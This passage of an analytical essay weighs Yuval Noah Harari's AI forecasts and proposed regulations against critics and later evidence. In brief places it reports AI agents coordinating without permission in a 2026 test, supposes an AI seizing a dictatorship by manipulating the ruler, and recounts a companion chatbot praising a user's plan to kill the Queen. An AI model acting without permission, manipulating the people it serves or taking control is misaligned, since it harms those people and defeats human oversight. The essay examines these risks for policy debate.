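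Romania is a better example for Harari. In December 2024, its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for that round's winner, Călin Georgescu. The alleged manipulation worked through TikTok's recommendations rather than AI-written speech, and it is unclear how many votes it changed.

By the November 2026 US midterms, AI had become an ordinary campaign tool. Campaigns and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to a count Nieman Lab reported that month. The Wesleyan Media Project found no disclosure on more than 70% of the 220 partly AI-made videos it had collected by October. Harari's forecast that AI would enter political speech has therefore come true, but the spending doesn't show that the ads changed votes, and his suggestion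 that AI would decide elections has little support so far.

The competition for intimacy has also begun, though most people use chatbots for other things. OpenAI researchers estimated in 2025 that about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. When the company replaced its GPT-4o model that August, some users wrote that they had lost a friend, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Since ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people.

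Harari predicted in the *Economist* essay that the world might see the first cults whose sacred texts were written by a non-human intelligence. In 2025 *Rolling Stone* reported on people who posted mystical chatbot writings about spirals and recursion on Reddit and Discord, and shared prompts that made other chatbots write the same way. Some observers called the movement "spiralism." It fits his description only loosely, because the groups revered such texts but had no known leader or organisation, and users had prompted the chatbots to produce much of the material. Harari never said how large or lasting a cult would have to be, so almost any online group could count as confirmation.

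### Dictators who never sleep

In his 2018 *Atlantic* essay "Why Technology Favors Tyranny," Harari warned that AI would remove democracy's practical advantages. *Nexus* repeats this warning and adds that AI is also a danger to dictators.

Harari says in the Big Think talk that the Soviet Union never had enough secret police to follow every citizen, or enough analysts to read the reports, so many sat unread in the archives. AI can watch everybody and read everything around the clock. He thinks this would be hard on people in any country because life would become "one long job interview," in which something stupid but legal that a student does at a party could count against her twenty years later when she applies to become a judge.

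The evidence supports the forecast of more effective repression, but not yet the forecast of total surveillance. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched records of unrest in China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition systems. Officials bought more systems after protests, and there was later less unrest in places with more systems. The companies that won the contracts also later developed more new products, including commercial ones.

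This last finding counts against LeCun's claim, made to Harari, that countries which use AI to control people would "inevitably fall behind," as the Ottoman Empire did after it restricted printing. Harari called that wishful thinking. He replied that Nazi Germany led the West in rockets and jet aircraft, and defeated France in 1940 although the economic balance favoured the Allies. So far Harari has the stronger argument, since Chinese companies now make some of the world's best openly available models.

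Dictators may come to be controlled by their own AI systems. Harari's precedent is the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what news reached him. An AI would have to get past courts, newspapers and voters to take over a democracy, but it might only have to manipulate one suspicious man to take over a dictatorship. This is plausible but very hard to test. No such case has come to light, and outsiders might not recognise one, because the dictator would still be signing the orders.

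### Trust, money and algorithms

At Keio University's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* in 2025, Harari said that people have spent thousands of years learning to trust strangers and now rely on food and medicine from the other side of the world, but have no such experience with AI. In his August 2026 interview with *The Economist*, he called trust the most important asset in the world and said it was moving from humans to algorithms.

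Finance was his main example, since money depends on trust between strangers. In ИноСМИ's Russian translation, he says few people understand the financial system even now, and that AI will invent instruments much more complicated than bonds and shares. Humans would then be like cows, whose lives depend on cheques and shares they can't understand. If the market crashed, nobody could tell a president why, or why the AI recommended a particular remedy. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that he agreed with Elon Musk that money would disappear within ten years, and that he thought the world might have crossed "some critical thresholds" by 2028. The 2028 forecast can't be tested unless he says what the thresholds are.

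Something like Harari's crash has already happened on a small scale. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push the Dow Jones index down by nearly 1,000 points within minutes. US regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, but they did explain it, and exchanges then tightened the rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Bankers also built mortgage securities before 2008 that few people understood, and they did so without AI.

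His other evidence for the shift in trust is weaker. He told *The Economist* that cryptocurrencies are essentially money created by AI, and that people trust them because they distrust bankers. But Bitcoin follows fixed rules that a person wrote. Harari himself says in the Big Think talk that a coffee machine that only carries out its makers' instructions is not AI, and by that test Bitcoin isn't either.

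He also says that people who distrust journalists fully trust the algorithms that choose their news. According to 林 (2026), in *哈拉瑞倫敦談AI* ("Harari on AI in London"), he repeated the point in London that October and advised his audience to join communities of real people they trust. But people can use a feed because it is convenient, without trusting it. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. Dependence on algorithms is growing, but trust in them seems to be growing more slowly than Harari says.

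### Why the optimists expect things to go well

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay that Harari quotes in *Nexus* and argues against. Andreessen writes that decades of research show smarter people do better at almost everything, from school and work to health and raising children, and that humanity used its intelligence to create medicine, science and modern living standards. He argues that AI can make everyone more intelligent by giving every child an endlessly patient tutor and every scientist and political leader an expert assistant. He expects the benefits to spread because the companies that own AI will want to sell it to as many people as possible, as happened with computers and phones. He describes AI as mathematics and code that people own and control, and says it no more wants to kill anyone than a toaster does. He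 therefore considers building and spreading it a moral obligation.

Harari grants part of this, acknowledging in *Nexus* that better information has saved enormous numbers of children from diseases that used to kill them. He disagrees with the optimists about wisdom. He told Jiménez Barca that humans are a thousand times more powerful than their Stone Age ancestors, "but not a thousand times happier."

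Experiments with AI tutors partly support both men. In Nigeria, a World Bank trial found that six weeks of after-school lessons with a chatbot and a teacher raised students' test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large gain for a short programme. When Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish students access to GPT-4 in mathematics, the students' practice scores rose by 48%, but they then did 17% worse than other students in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

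LeCun's case for optimism relies more on people's ability to adapt than on intelligence. He expects everyone to have a staff of AI assistants smarter than themselves, and thinks this should worry them no more than good employees worry a manager. Printing contributed to Europe's religious wars, he told Harari, but it also brought science and democracy. In his view, companies correct a product when they see that it does harm. He thinks young people who grew up with the internet take everything on it "with a huge grain of salt," and that older people are the ones who fall for clickbait.

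Some evidence supports this. A study of Facebook users during the 2016 US election found that people over 65 shared nearly seven times as many articles from fake-news sites as the youngest adults did. But younger adults did worse when University of Cambridge psychologists tested Americans in 2023 on telling true headlines from false ones. Only 11% of those under 30 got a high score, compared with 36% of those over 65.

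LeCun's remedy for concentrated power is openness. He argued that no single company should own the assistants through which people see the world, and that billions of people should build them together, following Wikipedia's example. This is a better answer to Harari's question about who controls AI than the one in Andreessen's essay. But openness also makes abuse easier, because anyone can retrain an open model. Hackenburg and colleagues found that special training could make a small open model about as persuasive as the far larger GPT-4o.

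Harari's main reply to LeCun was that "transitions are dangerous," even when things turn out well in the long run. Industrial technology eventually made people richer, but societies learned to live with it only after Nazism, Soviet communism and two world wars. They survived because their weapons weren't powerful enough to destroy everyone, and he doubts they would survive similar mistakes with AI and nuclear bombs. He makes the same argument about jobs. LeCun expects new jobs to replace old ones over ten or fifteen years, and thinks politics will decide who gets the new wealth. Harari also expects new jobs, but asks who would retrain millions of Bangladeshi textile workers if machines in Europe could make shirts more cheaply. He said that Hitler came to power after Germany had only four years of high unemployment following the crash of 1929.

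Election studies complicate the German example. They have found that unemployed Germans turned more to the Communists than to the Nazis, and that Nazi support grew faster where the government's spending cuts and tax rises were harsher. So the damage depended partly on how the government responded to the crisis. This supports LeCun's view that such outcomes are political choices, but it doesn't remove Harari's worry that governments will choose badly while there is still time to choose. LeCun's historical examples can't settle the matter, because they come only from civilisations that survived such transitions.

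Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, stands somewhere between them. He praised *Nexus* on its cover, and in November 2026 he and Harari discussed whether vastly greater intelligence will help people understand themselves or make the world harder to comprehend (*On the Eve of Abundance*, The Humanist Review, 2026). A year earlier, in the essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman had proposed extremely capable AI for purposes such as medicine and clean energy, with limits on its autonomy so that humans stay in charge. He also wants an AI companion for everyone, but has argued that companies should not build AI that seems to be a conscious person. That would remove one source of false intimacy, but it would not stop the 95% assistant that Harari described to LeCun, which needs only to be useful enough that people stop checking what it tells them, without ever pretending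 to be human.

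## The rules Harari proposes and the objections to them

Harari has proposed rules for AI since 2023, in essays, speeches and the last part of *Nexus*. Most copy existing rules for other things, such as medicines, banknotes or a family doctor's records.

### Testing before release

In *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, a reprint of his 2023 *Economist* essay, Harari asks for an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for AI and says "we need it yesterday." A company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the FDA has reviewed its trials and approved it. Some fear that similar checks on AI would make democracies fall behind autocracies. Harari replies that unregulated AI would cause social chaos, which helps autocrats.

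At a United Nations summit in July 2023, Harari said it was crucial to slow down the deployment of AI, not its development. The Sociable's *While we are learning to use AI* (2023) quotes his comparison with a dangerous virus, which is less of a threat while it stays in the laboratory. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, because viruses do escape, as SARS did from a Beijing laboratory in 2004. Similarly, the AI agents that METR found coordinating without permission in 2026 were taking part in a company's test, not serving customers.

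Drugs are easier to test than AI models. A trial usually tests one product for one illness, but people use the same model to write poems and to look for security flaws, and its maker may change it every few weeks. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has a chapter on these difficulties. So some AI-ethics critics take the idea of testing AI like drugs seriously, whatever they think of Harari's claim that AI is an alien intelligence.

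American states have so far required disclosure rather than approval. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks, as well as incident reports within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

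The European Union's AI Act does require checks before sale for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, though companies carry out many of these checks themselves. Shortly before most of the Act took effect in August 2026, Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported a political agreement that postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Harari's demand is therefore partly met. Companies must describe their safety checks, and some will have to let outsiders audit them, but no American or European regulator has to approve a powerful general-purpose model before its release.

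Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, said in 2023 that governments should not regulate AI until they saw "meaningful harm." American drug law developed in roughly this way. Congress required safety testing in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed about 100 people. Harari fears that the first big mistake with AI could be too large to learn from.

The economist Pierre Lemieux, writing for Econlib, shares some of Harari's worries. When a reader commented that political content had never been in short supply, Lemieux asked him to imagine 100 million bots arguing for a conspiracy theory. But he objects to making the state the regulator. He calls it a "tragic illusion" that a state in control of AI would protect people from robots rather than turn the robots on the disobedient. He thinks AI is safer if individuals, companies and decentralised governments share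 it.

China's rules lend his objection some support. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion, and its output must reflect "core socialist values." This system is closer to the FDA-style agency Harari proposes than anything in the West, and it also censors. A licensing body in a democracy would at least have to answer to courts and newspapers, and it could refuse a release without running the AI system itself.

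Yann LeCun disagrees with Harari but still accepts considerable regulation. He told Grallet and Pons that AI products should go through certification, like other technology, and that companies should deploy large systems slowly and under public scrutiny, but he objects to limits on research. His position in May 2023 was close to what Harari told the United Nations two months later. It is hard to reconcile with LeCun's support for open models, which anyone can alter after certification.

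### From the pause letter to superintelligence

Harari had asked for more in March 2023, when he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The letter called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

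LeCun thought a pause made sense only if a superintelligent system would take over the world the minute someone switched it on, an idea he called "ridiculous." He thought the problem was slow governments. He said Facebook had once asked several democracies to define acceptable content, and only France had discussed it. Harari answered that this showed why society needs time. The example supports him, but it also suggests that a six-month pause would be far too short.

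Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots," a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, rejected the letter for a different reason. They wrote that it spread hype about imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. They wanted companies to document their training data and answer for the harm their products cause. They also backed one of the letter's own proposals, for systems that help people recognise synthetic media. A six-month pause would have done nothing for badly paid data workers, but rules about today's harms may not cover a system with new abilities.

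In May 2024 Harari and 24 co-authors, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They also wanted governments to set up expert oversight bodies that could act quickly, and to make developers show that their systems were safe. They said governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if dangerous abilities appeared. The University of Oxford's announcement compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the FDA's $6.7 billion.

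No government has imposed the one-third rule. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to controlling superintelligence, but it dissolved the team responsible the same month the *Science* paper came out.

Harari then signed the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Harari as calling superintelligence "completely unnecessary," since controllable tools could deliver AI's benefits more safely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal only demanded adequate safety measures and was not really a ban.

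The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence." The poll doesn't show that, because people who dislike the lack of regulation may still want the race or have no opinion about it. No country has adopted the ban.

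When Maria Ressa asked Harari in October 2026 whether AI development should stop or pause, he said this was "obviously not what we advocate." According to The Nerve, he wanted people to use existing AIs in medicine and transport and to give up the race to superintelligence, which he called "almost religious." That answer is hard to reconcile with the letter he signed in 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months. If companies kept to existing AIs, that would also be a pause, and it would last much longer than six months.

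He presumably means that useful, limited systems could still improve. But companies now train general models and find out afterwards what those models can do. The statement's organisers define superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, but nobody has agreed which tasks count or how to test AI on them. A regulator would need such a test to enforce the ban.

### Counterfeit humans

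In the *Economist* essay, Harari writes that "the first regulation I would suggest" is to require AI to disclose that it is AI. Harari (2024), in *Why we should ban AI that pretends to be human*, adds a ban on "counterfeit humans," such as bots that pose as people on social media. He would welcome AIs in classrooms and clinics if they were identified as AIs. In *Nexus* he credits the philosopher Daniel Dennett with comparing fake humans to counterfeit money, since money keeps its value partly because states punish forgers. Mollman (2023), in *Tech execs should face ‘20 years in jail’ for letting A.I. bots*, reports that Harari wanted 20-year jail sentences for anyone who fakes people, and for platforms that allow it without effective countermeasures.

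Harari says nobody bothered to outlaw fake humans before AI because nobody could make them. But California passed a law in 2018 against passing bots off as people to sell something or influence a vote. Since January 2026, the state has also required operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI wherever a reasonable user might mistake it for a person, and to remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours. Utah has had a disclosure law since 2024, and AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026) reports one in Nebraska that takes effect in July 2027.

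In the European Union, companies have had to design chatbots to identify themselves as AI since 2 August 2026, unless this is already obvious. The 2026 amendments gave companies with generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it. Harari has largely got the disclosure rule he wanted for commercial chatbots there. The penalties are financial, though, and platform managers do not face 20 years in prison for hosting fake people.

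Harari replies to free speech objections by saying that free speech is a human right and bots have no claim to it. But people usually run the bots, and American courts protect a person's right to speak anonymously. Pasquale (2018), in *Preventing a Posthuman Law of Freedom of Expression*, argued that disclosure rules would be constitutional even if bots' output counted as protected expression. Harari would allow any bot that identifies itself, so he is proposing a labelling rule, which is easier to defend than a ban.

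A ban on undisclosed AI would be hard to enforce. The Reddit forum where Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments already had one, and its moderators found out only when the researchers told them. The comparison with money is also weak, because a central bank issues every genuine banknote and can recognize one, while people have no issuer who could vouch for them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded a company that scans people's irises to prove they are human. If everyone needed such proof to speak online, whoever ran the register would have a great deal of power.

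A label may not stop manipulation either. Harari's own example in the 2024 essay is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Sarai, his companion on the Replika app, had called his plan "very wise." Chail had created Sarai himself, so he knew without a label that it was an AI. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans policy arguments written by AI, and found that labelling the arguments as AI-written did not make them less persuasive.

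### What platforms amplify and what they know

Harari wants companies to be held responsible for what their algorithms promote. Main Vision's blog post *Blue Birds and a Mastodon Talking* paraphrases him as saying that this differs from liability for what users write, because an algorithm that picks posts does an editor's job. *Nexus* adds that no unsupervised algorithm should curate key public debates, and that a human institution should vet the principles platforms use to amplify some voices and silence others.

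American law is unsettled on this. Section 230, a 1996 statute, protects platforms from most claims over users' posts. In August 2024 a federal appeals court held that the statute did not protect TikTok from a claim that it had recommended a choking challenge to a ten-year-old girl, who died. But a month earlier the Supreme Court had said that selecting and arranging posts can be protected speech. That would make it hard for an official body to vet the principles behind a feed, which Lemieux would probably welcome. The EU comes closer to meeting Harari's demand, because its Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their recommendation systems create.

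*Nexus* also sets out four principles for democracies that collect data about their citizens:

- Benevolence means using a person's data to help and not manipulate them, as a family doctor does.
- Decentralisation means never keeping all the information in one place. A national medical database may save lives, but Harari would not let anyone merge it with police, bank or insurance records, and he calls some inefficiency "a feature, not a bug."
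- Mutuality means that when governments and companies watch citizens more, citizens should watch them more. Verdict reports that he applied this to the Covid-19 pandemic, when he wanted closer scrutiny of government spending to accompany the tracking of people's movements.
- Room for change and rest means that a system should neither fix people in place, as the Hindu caste system did, nor demand that they keep changing without a break.

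European law covers much of this. Since 2018 companies have had to state why they collect personal data, and people can ask to see it or have it deleted. The AI Act has banned some kinds of social scoring and harmful manipulation since February 2025. The United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law. A law that guarantees rest is hard to imagine, since an employer can demand constant retraining without breaking a rule about data.

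Harari doubts that lawmakers can foresee every danger, so he puts most of his hope in "living institutions" that find and correct problems as they appear. According to *Nexus, by Yuval Noah Harari*, these institutions would audit algorithms with the help of other algorithms, grant or refuse a seal of approval, and explain their findings in stories the public can follow. He admits that someone must then check the auditing algorithms, and that technology alone can't solve this problem.

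Australian Book Review's *Out of the loop* (2024) observes that Harari doesn't discuss new proposals for guardrails. He also doesn't say who would appoint the auditors or what would stop the companies from capturing them. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is fairly close to his idea because it keeps developing new tests as models improve. But companies give it access voluntarily, and it can't block a release.

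### Should an AI be a legal person?

At Davos in January 2026, Harari asked every government whether it would recognise AIs as legal persons. A legal person has its own legal rights and duties, such as the right to own property or sue in court. Companies are legal persons in many countries, and Harari pointed out that some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India are too.

Future of Citizenship's *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood* explains why legal personhood is useful for companies. It spreads risk across a group, so the president of an apartment building's board can order a new staircase without risking her savings if someone falls.

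In the speech, transcribed by Digital Watch, Harari argued that such personhood had always been a fiction because executives or trustees made the decisions. But an AI, he said, could soon manage a bank account, file a lawsuit and run a company by itself. He asked what other countries would do if the United States recognised millions of AIs as persons, and these then founded companies and invented financial products no human understood. He warned that bots had already acted as persons on social media for a decade because nobody had decided in time whether to allow it.

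Some American states had barred AI personhood before Harari raised the question. Idaho did so in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023. Utah's law, which AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024) records as enacted in May 2024, forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, animals or bodies of water. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House of Representatives voted 94 to 2 for its own bill on the subject, and in April Tennessee's legislature passed a bill that excludes AI from the legal definition of a natural person.

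Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, also wants to deny AI personhood, but for the opposite reason. Harari thinks AI is not a tool, while Maynard told reporters that it is a man-made tool and should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) calls such laws premature because they close the question permanently while research on AI minds continues. That overstates their permanence, since a legislature can repeal a statute. Taking rights away from AIs that already owned companies would probably be harder. The objection is stronger against bills that declare AI incapable of consciousness, because legislators can't settle that question by voting on it.

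"Future of Citizenship" criticizes Harari for offering no alternative. If a system acts on its own and is not a person, someone else has to pay for the damage, and lawmakers have begun to specify who. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed or used an AI from escaping liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. New EU product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products sold after 9 December 2026.

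The state bans may still fail to prevent what Harari fears most, because an AI doesn't need legal rights to control a company. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued for more than a decade that American law on limited liability companies may already let people form such a company and leave software in charge. Even if courts disagree with him, Utah's ban would not stop a human owner from approving whatever the AI decides.
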